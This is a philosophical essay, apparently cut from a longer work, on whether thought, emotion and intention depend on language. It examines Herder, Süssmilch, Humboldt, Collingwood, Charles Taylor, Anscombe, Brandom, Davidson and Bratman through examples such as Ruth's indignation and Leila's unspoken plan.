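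1. To recognise something in the human way is to be aware that it is this thing and not another.
2. We can recognise the difference between two things only through a third, which serves as a mark.
3. So someone who recognises the sheep must single out a mark, such as its bleating, and keep it as a sign for remembering the sheep.
4. A sign by which we distinctly call an idea to mind is a word, even if nobody ever utters it.
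5. So the first act of reflection already involves a word, and language begins with it.

The second premise threatens a regress. To know the sheep by its bleating, the listener must recognise the sound as the one he heard before. If this also requires a mark, he will need a mark of the bleating, then a mark of that mark, and so on. If it doesn't, some recognition is possible without a mark, and the premise is false. Herder might reply that the bleating stands out by itself, but this fits badly with his claim that reflection directs attention freely. Sommer (2019), in *Fichte, Herder, and Condillac on Language and the Social Cultivation of Reason*, finds the example surprising for this reason, because the bleating catches the listener's attention unexpectedly, without his choosing to attend to it. Perhaps the freedom lies in then taking the sound as the mark of the sheep. This defence is reasonable,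 but it makes the argument depend entirely on the fourth premise.

Herder mostly relies here on the rhetorical question "What else is that but a word?" An instrumentalist can answer that the mark is a feature of the sheep. Dark clouds are a mark by which we can recognise coming rain, but they aren't a word for it. Robert Stainton, a philosopher of language, raises the same difficulty in *Herder and Pragmatics* (2013), his review of a book by Forster. He says he cannot tell whether Herder's marks are contents or signs that carry contents, or whether they are public. If they are contents, the argument shows only that recognising a sheep requires some idea of what distinguishes sheep, and Locke would accept that.

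Herder does give the mark one property that words have and clouds lack. The soul, he says, "bleated internally" when it chose the sound as a reminder, so the mark can occur when no sheep is present. But a remembered sound may be only a memory. A dog that pricks up its ears in its sleep may be remembering a whistle, and we would not say it has a word for its owner. Herder needs the person to take the remembered sound as standing for the sheep. He accused Condillac of assuming this ability without explaining it, but he does not explain it either and makes it part of human nature.

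It matters less that the mark is a sound, because nothing in the five steps requires one. A black patch on the sheep's face would also do. In a later passage of the *Treatise on the Origin of Language*, however, Herder argues that hearing had to be our first teacher of language, because sight presents too many things at once and touch is too obscure. He imagines a blind and mute man on a lonely island who would still name things inwardly by their sounds. The tree would be the rustler, the wind the whistler and the spring the trickler. Herder says this would fail if the man were also deaf. That now looks like a mistake, because deaf people have visual sign languages.

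### Süssmilch's circle

Johann Peter Süssmilch, a Berlin clergyman and member of the Academy, had used a similar circle to argue that language came from God. In a work published in 1766, he claimed that people cannot use reason without language, and that nobody could invent language without using reason. Human beings would therefore have needed language already in order to invent it. Since they do have language, he concluded, God must have taught it to them.

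Herder replies that the circle counts equally against a divine teacher. A pupil must already be able to think distinctly to understand even the first syllable as a word rather than repeat it like a parrot. By Süssmilch's own premise, such a pupil already has language. Herder adds that the same is true of children. Parents use words to draw a child's attention to distinctions, but the child must also work out the language for herself.

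Herder avoids the circle by denying that either reason or language had to come first. If the first distinct thought and the first inner word are the same event, neither had to precede the other. This view is why he is the usual starting point for neither-first accounts. But it doesn't explain how the event came about. Two things that depend on each other may both be absent, so we still need to know how human beings came to have both. Herder treats that question as settled by what human beings are, so his argument is better as an account of what reflection consists in than as a history of its origin.

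Herder also thinks Süssmilch proved too little. Süssmilch had shown only that complicated operations such as abstraction do not go well without signs, whereas Herder claims that even the simplest judgment requires a mark. He concedes that we can do a little abstract thinking without "sensuous signs", and that other beings might do more. This suggests that a mark need not be anything like a spoken or imagined word, which makes Herder's claim more plausible but also easier for an instrumentalist to accept.

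Süssmilch also cited a case that is awkward for Herder: reports of human children who had grown up among bears and apparently had no language. Herder compares them to a plant that grows crooked under a stone, and points out that they learned to talk after their rescue, which no bear ever did. This shows that the children had a capacity that bears lack, but not that they had any inner words while they lived in the forest. Herder can't appeal to the capacity alone, because he ridicules Süssmilch's idea of an "ability for reason" that is not yet any use of reason. He has to say that the children were reflecting all along, if only dimly, and he offers no evidence for this.

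### A language that nobody speaks

Herder says that a solitary man in the forest would have invented language even if he never spoke it, and that a person who was mute all his life would have language in his soul. An instrumentalist might welcome this, because the solitary man has a thought before he meets anyone to share it with, and when he finally speaks, he conveys something that was already in his mind. Locke allowed that we use words to record our thoughts for ourselves as well as to communicate them, and Fodor would say that the solitary man thinks in an inner language. Sommer describes the first use of signs in Herder's account as "a kind of private language".

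The strongest evidence against this reading comes a little later in the *Treatise*, where Herder says he cannot think the first human thought without engaging in dialogue in his soul, or at least striving to. He concludes that the first thought prepares us for dialogue with other people, and that the first mark is both a word for the person who grasps it and a "communication word" for others.

If this is right, the inner word differs from what Locke and Fodor had in mind. For Locke, the idea is there first and the word records it, whereas for Herder there is no distinct idea of the sheep until there is a mark. For Fodor, speaking involves putting inner words into English or French, but the solitary's word for the sheep is already a sound he could use to tell someone else about the sheep. So his thought comes before public speech in time, but it is expressible from the start, and expressivism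 requires only that thought be expressible.

But Herder doesn't show that the solitary's inner life is a dialogue. Suppose the solitary hears a goat bleat and thinks of it as "the bleating one". He may have made a mistake, or his word may have applied to goats all along. In a conversation, a companion who already used the word only for sheep could correct him. Alone, he might later notice that the goat has different hooves and decide to call it something else, but this could be either a correction or a change in what he means. A word needs a difference between right and wrong use, and recognising one sheep by its bleating does not provide it. Talking to himself can provide it only if he already means something definite by his word.

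One response is that the solitary could not have reflected at all without other people. The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte moved in this direction in a 1795 essay. Sommer explains his position by distinguishing two theses: that the capacities behind language differ in kind from those of animals, and that people develop these capacities by communicating. Condillac accepted the second thesis. Herder accepted the first but rejected the second, because he thought it would make human language continuous with animal cries. He held that adults differ from infants only in using reason more easily, more strongly and in more varied ways. Fichte accepted both theses. On Sommer's reading, he thought that we communicate by directing each other's attention, so that we attend to the same thing together.

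In Fichte's version, a child might learn to single out the bleating because her mother pointed to the sheep and imitated the sound. This seems a better explanation of how reflection develops, and Herder comes close to it when he says that parents guide their children's attention with words. But the child must be able to follow her mother's pointing, so she would need some understanding of what others are attending to before she has language. Instrumentalists would ask whether that understanding already includes thoughts.

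### Forster's three theses

Forster warns in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Johann Gottfried von Herder*, that the *Treatise* is "unrepresentative and inferior" compared with some of Herder's writings. He draws three theses from those other writings, above all from the *Fragments on Recent German Literature* (1767–8) and *On the Cognition and Sensation of the Human Soul* (1778).

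- Thought depends on language and is bounded by it. We can think only if we have a language, and we can think only what we can express in it.
- Meanings, or concepts, are usages of words. They are not the things that words refer to, Platonic forms or ideas in the mind.
- Concepts depend on sensation, including feeling. We reach concepts of things we can't sense by extending sensory ones through metaphor, and our sensations also depend on our concepts.

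The first thesis makes two separate claims, since a person might need a language to think at all and still have some thoughts that her language cannot express. Stainton quotes Herder's statement that a people has no idea for which it has no word, but adds that Herder also considered milder versions. The strong version is clearly wrong if it concerns single words. Many languages have a single word for the day before yesterday, and English speakers, who need four, have no trouble thinking about it. According to Forster, Herder normally avoids saying that thought simply is language, or inner language, which Forster considers untenable. It is easy to see why, since a child can recite a sentence without thinking about what it says.

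The second thesis gives Herder a reason, missing from the sheep example, to say that concepts depend on language. If having the concept of a sheep is being able to use a word for sheep correctly, he no longer has to call a remembered sound a word. As Stainton presents it, Herder's more ambitious argument is that all concepts require marks, concepts are word usages, and therefore all concepts depend on spoken language. But this is hard to reconcile with the solitary, who never speaks. It also depends on whether meaning is use. One of Herder's reasons for thinking so is that we judge whether people understand a concept by how well they use the word. An instrumentalist will reply that use is only our evidence of understanding, and that people use words as they do because of what they think.

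Stainton has a different objection. We regularly ask "Are you finished with the paper?" to get the newspaper, but that isn't what the sentence means. To set such cases aside, we would have to say which uses reflect the meaning without appealing to meaning again. He also points out that words such as "the" and "in" have no use by themselves, and that nobody knows how to work out the use of a whole sentence from the uses of its parts. These objections suggest that "use" needs a much more precise account before it can explain what a thought is, though they would not show that thought comes before language.

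The third thesis helps Herder extend his argument from sensory thoughts, such as recognizing a sheep by its bleat, to abstract ones. We speak of grasping an argument, and on his view we formed this concept from that of grasping a branch. If we did so by extending the use of a word, abstract concepts depend on language more obviously than sensory ones do. This seems plausible for "grasp", but less so for "if" and "not", which do not seem to be metaphors for anything we can sense.

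The *Treatise* has particular trouble with such words. Forster says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Johann Gottfried von Herder* that Herder then still implied that a language is merely a collection of words, and made grammar fundamental only in his *Ideas for the Philosophy of History of Humanity* (1784–91). But a list of names can't distinguish the thought that the wolf is chasing the sheep from the thought that the sheep is chasing the wolf. Herder calls the recognition of the sheep the soul's first judgment, and it may be a judgment, since the animal either is or isn't the one that bleated before, but most of what we think requires words that combine.

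### Hamann and the question of who came first

Johann Georg Hamann, a friend from Herder's student days in Königsberg, said more bluntly that reason depends on language. "Reason is language," he wrote to Herder in 1784. In his *Metacritique of the Purism of Reason*, written the same year, he argued that Kant had tried to purify reason of everything it owes to tradition, experience and language, and that this was impossible because we reason in words, which get their meaning from the way people have used them. Taken literally, Hamann's slogan identifies thought with language, which Herder avoided doing. Hamann's argument against Kant depends only on the weaker claim that there is no reasoning without words.

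The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, among others, credited Hamann with discovering that thought depends on language and passing the discovery on to Herder. Forster thinks instead that Herder held his first two theses by the mid-1760s and that Hamann later adopted them under his influence. Hamann's early writing supports Forster. In *Aesthetica in nuce* (1762), he described speaking as translating thoughts into words, which is much closer to Locke than to the letter of 1784. He had written in 1760 about how a people's language and opinions influence each other, but an instrumentalist can accept such influence. Stainton, following Forster, names Leibniz, Wolff, Rousseau and Condillac among those who had noted before either man that thought depends on language in some way.

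## How finding the words can settle what one thinks

Herder's argument about the sheep concerns someone who has no words yet. Another argument for expressivism, which we can call the argument from articulation, starts from people who can speak but do not yet know what they think or feel.

1. Before we put a thought or feeling into words, it is sometimes indeterminate, which means that nothing settles exactly which thought or feeling it is.
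2. Once we have found the right words, it is determinate.
3. Finding the words made it determinate.
4. So expressing the thought or feeling is part of what makes it the one it is.

An instrumentalist can reject the first step by saying that our thought was already definite and we merely didn't know what it was, just as a distant animal is either a dog or a fox even if we can't tell which. She can also accept the first two steps and reject the third, since a vague thought might become precise because we went on thinking about it, and the words might only record the result. Even if every step is right, the conclusion covers only thoughts that began as indeterminate, and someone who sees that a door is locked doesn't usually have to search for words to settle what she thinks.

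### Versions from Humboldt to Merleau-Ponty

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian statesman and linguist who developed Herder's ideas, made the most general claim. In his main work on language, published posthumously in 1836, he calls language "the formative organ of thought". He also writes that speech makes inner mental activity external. Koo (2008), in *The Expressivist Conception of Language and World*, argues that this does not imply the activity already had a definite content, since Humboldt adds that thought cannot become distinct without a connection to the sound of words.

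Humboldt's explanation is that when I speak, my thought leaves my lips and comes back to my ear. It is still mine, but I can now consider it as I would any other object. Koo traces this idea to Kant, who held that to think about an object I must take many impressions as belonging to one thing. If a tower looks round from the road and square from the bridge, I have to treat these as conflicting appearances of a single tower. Kant thinks we do this by judging, and Humboldt adds that we cannot judge without language. He thinks this is true even of someone thinking silently and alone, though he also says we understand ourselves only after trying out our words on other people.

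Hearing one's own thought aloud often helps, as when reading a draft to a friend, but this doesn't show that there was no definite thought before. And if silent speech is enough to turn a thought into something we can examine, Humboldt needs to explain how language does this without sound returning to the ear.

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood applied the argument to emotion in *The Principles of Art* (1938). He describes a man who is aware of some disturbance in himself but feels helpless because he does not know what the emotion is. He learns what it is only by expressing it, whereas a carpenter knows what sort of table he wants before he makes it. Collingwood also distinguishes expressing an emotion from describing it. Saying "I am angry" puts my feeling in a class with many others, while expressing it makes clear this particular anger, at this person and for this reason. Most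 of this concerns knowledge, and an instrumentalist could agree that we learn what we feel by expressing it. Collingwood goes further when he says that expression changes how the emotion feels, because the sense of helplessness lifts. But words can change a feeling without being part of it, as when an ankle hurts less after a doctor says that it isn't broken.

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, wrote in *Thought and Language* (1934) that thought is completed in the word. He imagines wanting to tell someone that he saw a barefoot boy in a blue shirt running down the street. He has all of this in a single thought but must say it in separate words, one after another. Condillac had said something similar about a frightened person who learns to point first and grimace afterwards, and so separates her own ideas. Vygotsky's example shows that speaking can order a thought and divide it into parts.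 It is weaker evidence that speaking gives the thought its content, since Vygotsky presumably knew that the boy was barefoot before he said so.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher, held in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that speech completes a thought rather than translating one we have already made. He points out that even a familiar thing seems indeterminate until we remember its name. If thinking were complete without words, he argues, it would be hard to see why it tends towards expression. One might object that we often think in silence, but he answers that we are then mostly recalling thoughts we have already put into words. He also limits his claim to speech that says something for the first time, such as a writer's, and admits that most conversation uses meanings already available. This limit makes the claim more plausible, but the claim then also depends on the assumption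 that those meanings all came from earlier acts of expression.

### Rightness and the rats

Taylor turned these ideas into a general theory of language. In *The Importance of Herder* (1995), he opposes the "designative" view that words get their meaning by standing for objects. In *The Language Animal* (2016), he distinguishes two traditions, one running from Hobbes through Locke to Condillac and the other from Hamann through Herder to Humboldt. Forster, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Taylor calls theories in the first tradition "enframing" because they fit language into a picture of human life that does not mention language. Taylor prefers "constitutive" theories, on which language makes new purposes, kinds of behaviour and meanings possible.

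Taylor begins with Herder's complaint that the children in Condillac's account already understand what it is for a word to stand for something, and he tries to say what this understanding consists in. In his main example, which First Things' *Sensitivity to Intrinsic Rightness* quotes, a trainer has taught rats to go through a door marked with a triangle and not one marked with a circle. The rats get it right, and so do I when I see the triangle and say "triangle". But going through the door is right only because it leads to the cheese. If the trainer moved the cheese behind the circle door, the triangle door would become the wrong one, but "triangle" would still be the right word for the shape on it.

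1. A signal is right if it helps with some task that we can describe without mentioning language, such as getting cheese.
2. A descriptive word is right if the thing has the features that the word describes. We could call describing a task too, but we would have to say what counts as success by using notions such as truth or accuracy.
3. To use a word as a word, a creature must be sensitive to this second kind of rightness.
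4. So we cannot explain what it is to use words by citing only the tasks that signs help with, or the correlations between signs and surroundings.

A chimpanzee may sign "banana" only when there are bananas around. Taylor argues that the animal may simply know how to move its hands to get fruit or praise, so the fact that the sign matches the fruit doesn't show that the chimpanzee is trying to match it. He thinks that using a word requires some sense that it is the right one, and that a creature who could never say why it was right would only be responding to a signal. Forster doubts that other animals are always limited to signals, and cites Irene Pepperberg's research on parrots.

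Taylor's argument faces a more basic difficulty. Suppose that a creature without words believes the cheese is behind the triangle door, when the trainer has removed it. The belief is false, and would still be false if the trainer gave the creature some cheese anyway. An instrumentalist will say that beliefs are right or wrong in Taylor's second sense, and that sentences are right or wrong because they express beliefs. Taylor's argument is therefore strong against anyone who treats words as trained responses, but Locke and Fodor did not. It would count against them only if creatures without language could not have true or false beliefs.

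Taylor's own argument from rightness to expression starts with the body. Before we have language, we take up stances towards things by reaching for what we want or backing away from what we fear. According to Taylor, the reflective stance that Herder described must have grown out of these but cannot be another action of the same sort, since reaching and backing away succeed or fail in ways that have nothing to do with language. He concludes that it must be an expressive action, which both brings about the new stance and shows it to others. This explains how reflection could be public from the start, but it doesn't rule out someone taking up the stance without any outward act, as Herder's silent man in the forest did.

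Taylor also infers that nobody could have just one word. To know that "triangle" is right for a shape, I need other words that would be wrong for it and some way of saying what makes the difference. Reviewing *The Language Animal* in *Times Higher Education*, Jane O'Grady objects that this leaves a chicken-and-egg problem about how such a system could get started. A child's first sounds may become words only as she learns others, but then there must be something between a signal and a word, and Taylor's sharp contrast between the two leaves little room for it. In *The Language Animal by Charles Taylor*, Caldwell asks how translation would be possible if meaning belonged to a language as a whole, since the instructions on a medicine must mean the same thing in Swedish and Italian. This is a problem for the strongest kind of holism, but not for the claim that thinking requires some language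 or other.

### From anger to indignation

Smith describes how, on Taylor's view, language makes certain relationships, emotions and moral standards possible. Saying "sorry", for example, lets two people be reconciled. The content of some emotions depends on the words we find for them, and Smith gives the example of an unclear feeling that someone comes to identify as indignation rather than anger. Some moral standards move us only when someone expresses them well.

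Suppose Ruth's manager cancels her holiday a week before it starts. She goes home upset and snaps at her brother, who asks what is wrong. She says she is disappointed about the holiday, but this doesn't seem right, because she would still be upset if she got the week back. She says she is angry with her manager, which is true, but she is also angry with the driver who splashed her on the way home. Then she says, "He promised me that week, and he only took it because he knew I wouldn't complain," and now she feels indignant.

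Indignation includes the judgment that someone has done wrong, which affects what Ruth feels and wants. An apology would now matter more to her than another week off. She would feel much the same if her manager had treated a colleague this way. Her feeling would be misplaced if he had never promised her anything. She also now aims to get him to admit what he did. Taylor would say that her words helped to make her feeling indignation, and did not simply label a feeling that was already there.

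An instrumentalist could reply that Ruth was indignant all along, which is why getting the week back would not have been enough. To decide between these descriptions, we would have to know how she would have reacted earlier. If her manager had rung during the journey home to offer a different week and she would have accepted it cheerfully, she was probably not yet indignant, but if she would have told him that this wasn't the point, she probably was. People surely differ in this respect, so we probably sometimes discover what we feel by talking and sometimes settle it.

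But even when we settle what we think by talking, something other than the words might settle it. Žanić (2017), in *The Power of Language*, makes this objection to Taylor's claim that calling people "cool" helped create a new attitude to life. Žanić thinks that people already had an "incipient conceptualization" of being cool, coloured by emotion, which became sharper when the word arrived. Similarly, Ruth might have begun to see her manager's decision as unfair before she said so. Žanić seems to agree with Taylor that the finished attitude did not precede the word, but holds that it is mainly our concepts that settle what we think, and that language expresses them only in fragments.

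Demmerling (2021), in *Gefühle und der begriffliche Raum des menschlichen Lebens*, holds the intermediate view that emotions do not presuppose language but that being able to use a language can change their content. This fits Ruth's case well, but Taylor needs a stronger claim. Ruth might not have become indignant without the conversation, but that would be equally true if the conversation had only caused her indignation. For language to be constitutive of indignation, judging that someone has done wrong must be impossible without a language. Caldwell reports Taylor's view that a chimpanzee can feel anger but not indignation. This view assumes, without argument, that such a judgment requires language.

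Relationships are an easier case. Ruth could not want an apology if there were no practice of apologising. Žanić objects that we can create new social facts without words, for example by raising a flag or putting a crown on someone's head. Taylor can accept this, since he counts gestures, rituals and works of art among the forms of expression that make human meanings possible. So words are not always necessary, but a coronation is still a public act of expression. Instrumentalists can agree that there would be no apologies or kings without shared symbols and still hold that most thoughts do not depend on such symbols.

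### How a wrong word can feel wrong

Ruth rejected "disappointed", just as the shopper rejected the suggestion that she was merely bored. The instrumentalist's point about the shopper applies to Ruth too. To know a word is wrong, she seems to need something definite to compare it with. This is probably the best argument against the claim that words settle what we think.

Expressivists can reply that we settle the standard itself as we find the words. Taylor argued in *What Is Human Agency?* (1977) that when we articulate what we care about, we try to be faithful to something that changes as we articulate it. A composer may know that a note is wrong before she knows how the finished tune will go. The notes she has already written rule out some continuations and leave many others open, and each note she adds rules out more. Similarly, Ruth's first attempt might have been wrong because it left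 out her manager, even though nothing had yet settled whether she was angry, hurt or indignant.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a composer who finds the right note doesn't usually say that she had it in mind all along, whereas people who find the right words often do. An expressivist might say that this sense of recognition is unreliable. A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues gives some support to this idea. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph before asking why they had chosen it. Most of the time people did not notice, and they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made. But because they had made a definite choice beforehand, the experiment shows only that we can be wrong about what we had in mind, and doesn't show that we had nothing definite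 in mind.

The expressivist reply also leaves it unclear how anyone could settle on the wrong words. Suppose Ruth is envious of a colleague who kept his holiday, but calls her feeling indignation because it sounds better. If her words settle what she feels, she can't be mistaken, because a mistake requires that something already count against the word "indignation" when she uses it. Taylor clearly wants to allow for self-deception, so he must accept that the feeling was at least partly determinate before she described it.

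If the earlier state already had a content that could be true or false, then some content came before the words, and the instrumentalist can start from there. If it had no content, we need to know how it could rule anything out. A feeling may be able to do so just as a foot can be wrong for a shoe without representing anything about shoes. An uneasy feeling might persist after one description and fade after another. This explanation is less convincing for thoughts. The woman at the seminar could tell her own objection from others just as good, which is hard to explain by a feeling of unease unless the unease was about something in particular.

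### Doubts about Taylor's two traditions

In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Forster agrees with Taylor that the tradition of Hamann, Herder and Humboldt is the better one, but he disputes how Taylor groups its opponents. Taylor regards much of the philosophy of language since the German logician Gottlob Frege as continuing the work of Hobbes, Locke and Condillac. Forster accepts that the earlier and later philosophers share an interest in description and in making language reliable for science. But Frege rejected Locke's view that meanings are ideas in people's minds, and Davidson explicitly held that there is no thought without language, a central claim of the tradition Taylor defends. Condillac doesn't fit the grouping neatly either, since Forster credits him with an early version of the view that metaphor is fundamental to language, which Taylor uses against Condillac's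 side.

Forster's main philosophical objection is that Taylor attacks two positions as if they were one. The first is that thought is independent of language, and the second is that the basic function of language is to describe. Someone could hold either without the other. Davidson accepted something like the second and rejected the first. Grice held that thought comes first but gave requests the same kind of analysis as statements. Taylor's point that we also use language to apologise, greet people and make metaphors is therefore a reason to reject the second position but not the first. Forster says an opponent could regard metaphors as simply a certain kind of thought. He also finds a tension in Taylor's use of rightness, because the clearest cases of a right word are descriptive ones like "triangle", and this may be all that someone who puts description first needs.

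Taylor replied to critics in 2017, at the end of a special issue of the journal *Dialogue* on *The Language Animal*. Cambridge University Press' *Shaping, not Describing* reports that he defended and developed his position there. One paper in the issue argued that the book moves from a speech-centred conception of language to a body-centred one. This would make it easier for Taylor to explain how language begins, since infants move and gesture before they talk. But the more he counts as expression, the less we can learn from his theory about whether thought depends on words.

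Forster also thinks that Taylor says too little about whether all thought depends on language. Taylor's longer arguments are that language helps to constitute moral values, social relations and political institutions. Forster suggests that the word "constitutive" may have misled Taylor. Democracy plausibly couldn't exist without language and the solar system obviously could, but we might still need language to think about the solar system. A concept may depend on language even if the thing it applies to does not. The ancient Greeks referred to the same sun as we do, for example, though their concept of it included being a god who acts for reasons.

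## Whether an intention can be understood apart from its expression

Once Ruth was indignant, she also aimed to get her manager to admit what he had done. Intentions have contents, as thoughts do, but we can express them by acting as well as by speaking. This gives expressivists more to count as expression, but it also makes apparent counterexamples easy to find, since people intend many things they never do or mention.

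Suppose Leila decides on Tuesday to promise her sister, at lunch on Sunday, that she will have their father to stay for the winter. She tells nobody and writes nothing down. She works out in her head which room he would have, and drops the idea of letting it to a student. On Friday she remembers how much she and her father quarrel, and changes her mind. Nobody ever finds out. It seems clear that from Tuesday to Friday she intended to make this promise, so any account of intention has to explain what made that true.

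### A cause behind the act, or a purpose in it

On one account of action, an intention is an inner state that causes an outer movement. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if I subtract my arm's going up from my raising my arm. A defender of this account can answer that it is the intention that made my arm go up. McDowell (2011) describes John Searle's version, in which a woman on a kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. When the light changes, her intention produces further intentions to move her legs, and these produce the movements. McDowell thinks there is only one intention, to cross the street, which she first waits to act on and then acts on.

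The inner state must also cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight. He realises he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands open. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Davidson accepted the causal picture but despaired of saying exactly what the right way was.

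On the other view, the purpose is in the action itself. Taylor argued in "Action as Expression" (1979) that action is the natural expression of desire. When a thirsty child reaches for a glass, we can see in her reaching that she wants it, and don't have to infer a separate state behind it. She may want it without reaching when something holds her back, for instance if her mother tells her to wait. According to Smith, Taylor thinks that we share with other animals the capacity to express purposes in action, and that speech develops from this capacity. If so, people become capable of silent plans like Leila's later, and such plans are a poor model for action in general.

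Taylor reads Hegel as holding that people start by striving for something, and only gradually come to understand what they are after and put it into words. In *Agency, Intention, and the Expressive Determination of Content*, Brandom credits Taylor with seeing how this differs from Aristotle's account of potential. For Aristotle, what an acorn can become is definite before it grows, whereas Hegel thinks that what a person can do becomes definite only as she does it.

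Taylor can accept that Leila had an intention, since he allows that people learn to hold back. But he explains silent plans in general by their connection with action, and this does not explain what made hers a plan to make that promise, because she did nothing that could have revealed it.

### Anscombe on the stalking cat

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes three uses of the concept: expressing an intention for the future, acting intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. She begins with the first. In an example from the University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, a student says, "I am going to fail this exam." He may be predicting that he will fail, or he may have decided to. Anscombe argues that we should distinguish these by asking how he would justify what he said, and that we can't do so by looking for a special inner experience.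 He would support a prediction with evidence, such as how little he has studied, and an intention with a reason to fail, such as wanting to leave the school.

In her best-known example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. An intention is therefore more like an order than a description. This difference does not depend on the list being on paper, so it would also apply to Leila's plan.

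In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what the natural expression of an intention is, and tells us to look at a cat stalking a bird. Anscombe thinks this is a mistake. In her view, the cat's movements no more express an intention than an engine cutting out expresses the fact that the car will soon stop. A groan is a natural expression of pain, but she thinks we can express an intention only by convention, in words or in gestures with an agreed meaning. She still allows that animals such as cats can have intentions, though they cannot express them. Richter (2020) explains in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* that, for Anscombe, a bird may intentionally land on a twig to peck at some seed without intentionally landing in the sticky lime that a trapper has smeared there.

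Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that the bird intended one thing and not the other. Richard Moran and Martin Stone hold that without a verbal expression of the intention, we have no standard by which an action can be mistaken. Martin Gustafsson objects that this would make animals' intentions a fiction of ours, and appeals instead to what is good for birds of that kind. Richter thinks we can often just see what an animal is trying to do. It can be obvious that a dog is trying to eat chocolate, even though chocolate is bad for dogs. This seems right, and it means the simplest intentions do not need words to give them content.

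But the cat is stalking a bird in front of it, and nothing it does could count as preparing to stalk one on Sunday. Wittgenstein remarks soon afterwards that we say a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid he will beat it tomorrow. Leila's intention was about a particular day, and also about a promise. Wittgenstein's remark about intending to play chess applies to the promise, since Leila could not have intended to make one if people had no practice of promising. He adds that an intention is "embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions".

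### How a deed can change what we say someone intended

Brandom's reading of Hegel gives other people a larger role. Levine (2022), in *Brandom on Hegel and the Retrospective Determination of Intention*, uses the example of someone who sets out to burn down a blue house, but the fire spreads and burns down the red house next door too. Hegel distinguishes the person's purpose (*Vorsatz*), to burn down the blue house, from the intention (*Absicht*), which on Brandom's reading includes everything the finished deed turns out to contain. The agent has authority over the purpose, without which there would have been no action. The community has authority over how to describe the deed in terms of its consequences, and nobody can give those descriptions until the consequences are known.

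Brandom's example is someone who flips a switch to turn on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He says that she intended *of* an act that in fact alerted the burglar that she perform it, though she did not intend *that* she alert a burglar. Similarly, if I say that the man drinking champagne is an economist, and he is really drinking ginger ale, I have said *of* a man drinking ginger ale that he is an economist.

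This shows that we can truly describe an intention in terms the agent did not know, but it is less clear that anything she had in mind depended on what happened later. The woman at the switch meant to turn on the light whether or not there was a burglar, and Brandom agrees that we judge ordinary success and failure by the purpose she would have acknowledged. Levine also objects that Brandom loses a distinction that matters to Hegel, between consequences an agent should have foreseen, such as the fire's spreading, and pure accidents.

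A second part of Brandom's account is more convincing. Someone who intends to put a doorway in a wall must eventually intend to nail this board here, now, which she could not have intended when she began. Her intention becomes more definite as she works, and she revises her plans when things go wrong. But her first intention had enough content to guide this process, since otherwise the nailing would not count as carrying it out.

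Leila did nothing, so there was no deed to make her intention more definite. Brandom allows that later events can change the significance of an end that someone has given up. If Leila pays for a carer in January, we might say that the promise was her first plan for getting her father looked after. This puts her intention in a larger context, but on Tuesday she intended to promise her sister that he could stay, not to hire a carer. She had that intention even if she never does anything about it.

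### Davidson's squirrel house and Bratman's plans

Davidson once hoped to do without intentions as separate states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he held in 1963 that mentioning the intention with which someone acts just redescribes the action in terms of a desire and a belief. This account leaves out people who intend to act but have not acted yet. Davidson (1978) gives the example of someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything with the intention of getting one built, which he calls pure intending. He argues that once we accept that such a state exists, we have no reason to deny that the same kind of state is present when people do act.

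The philosopher Michael Thompson resists this conclusion. He argues that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, even if they have made hardly any progress. We do say "She is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before she has taken any steps. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to say what action someone is on the way to performing when they intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation, or intend not to be hit by a car on the way home. Leila's case is similar. We could count her working out the sleeping arrangements as progress towards the promise, but "being on the way" would then mean little more than having a plan.

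Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, tried to explain what having a plan involves. The Agent Communications Vault's *Two Faces of Intention* summarises his 1984 paper as saying that intentions are irreducible states of mind that belong to partial plans for the future, and that these plans help us coordinate what we do over time and with other people. The plans are partial because we can settle on an end and leave the details until later. Leila knew that she would make the promise on Sunday but not how she would put it. Her plan meant that she had to work out where her father would sleep, and it ruled out other options, such as letting the room. If she had only wished that her father could stay, she could have gone on considering a lodger.

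Bratman's account fits Leila's case best because it explains what her intention did while she had it, and it does so without mentioning expression. But Bratman takes for granted that she could have a plan with this content, which the instrumentalist still needs to explain. Calling her intention an inner state doesn't explain this, since an inner state could equally have been an intention to promise something else.

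### Expressed and expressible intentions

Leila's case shows that not every intention is expressed. Expressivists can instead claim that some kinds of intention require the capacity to express them. Leila's silence doesn't count against this claim, because she could have told her sister on Wednesday what she was going to do. A better counterexample would be a creature that could make a plan for Sunday but had no means of expressing it.

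The two reasons to accept the claim support different versions of it. The first is that some intentions are about things, such as promises, that exist only because people have languages or shared conventions. This is convincing, but we can't conclude much from it about intentions in general. Although nobody could intend to buy a train ticket before there were tickets, that doesn't mean intending depends on trade.

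The second reason concerns intentions to act at a distant time or under complicated conditions. Before a creature starts acting on such an intention, it seems that only what it would say could show that it intends to act on Sunday and not on Monday. An instrumentalist will answer that this concerns only how we find out about the intention. A squirrel-house builder who could not speak might still have a plan for Sunday, and might reveal it by getting out the wood that day. To rule this out, the expressivist would have to show that nothing about the builder before Sunday could make his plan a plan for Sunday, which requires a theory of content as well as a theory of action.

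### Is Grice's explanation circular?

On Grice's analysis, a speaker intends her hearer to believe something by recognising that she intends this. If some intentions require language, Grice may have tried to explain language by something that depends on it.

1. Grice explains what words mean through intentions of this complicated kind.
2. Only creatures with a language can have such intentions.
3. So we cannot explain what these intentions are without bringing in language.
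4. So Grice's explanation of language is circular.

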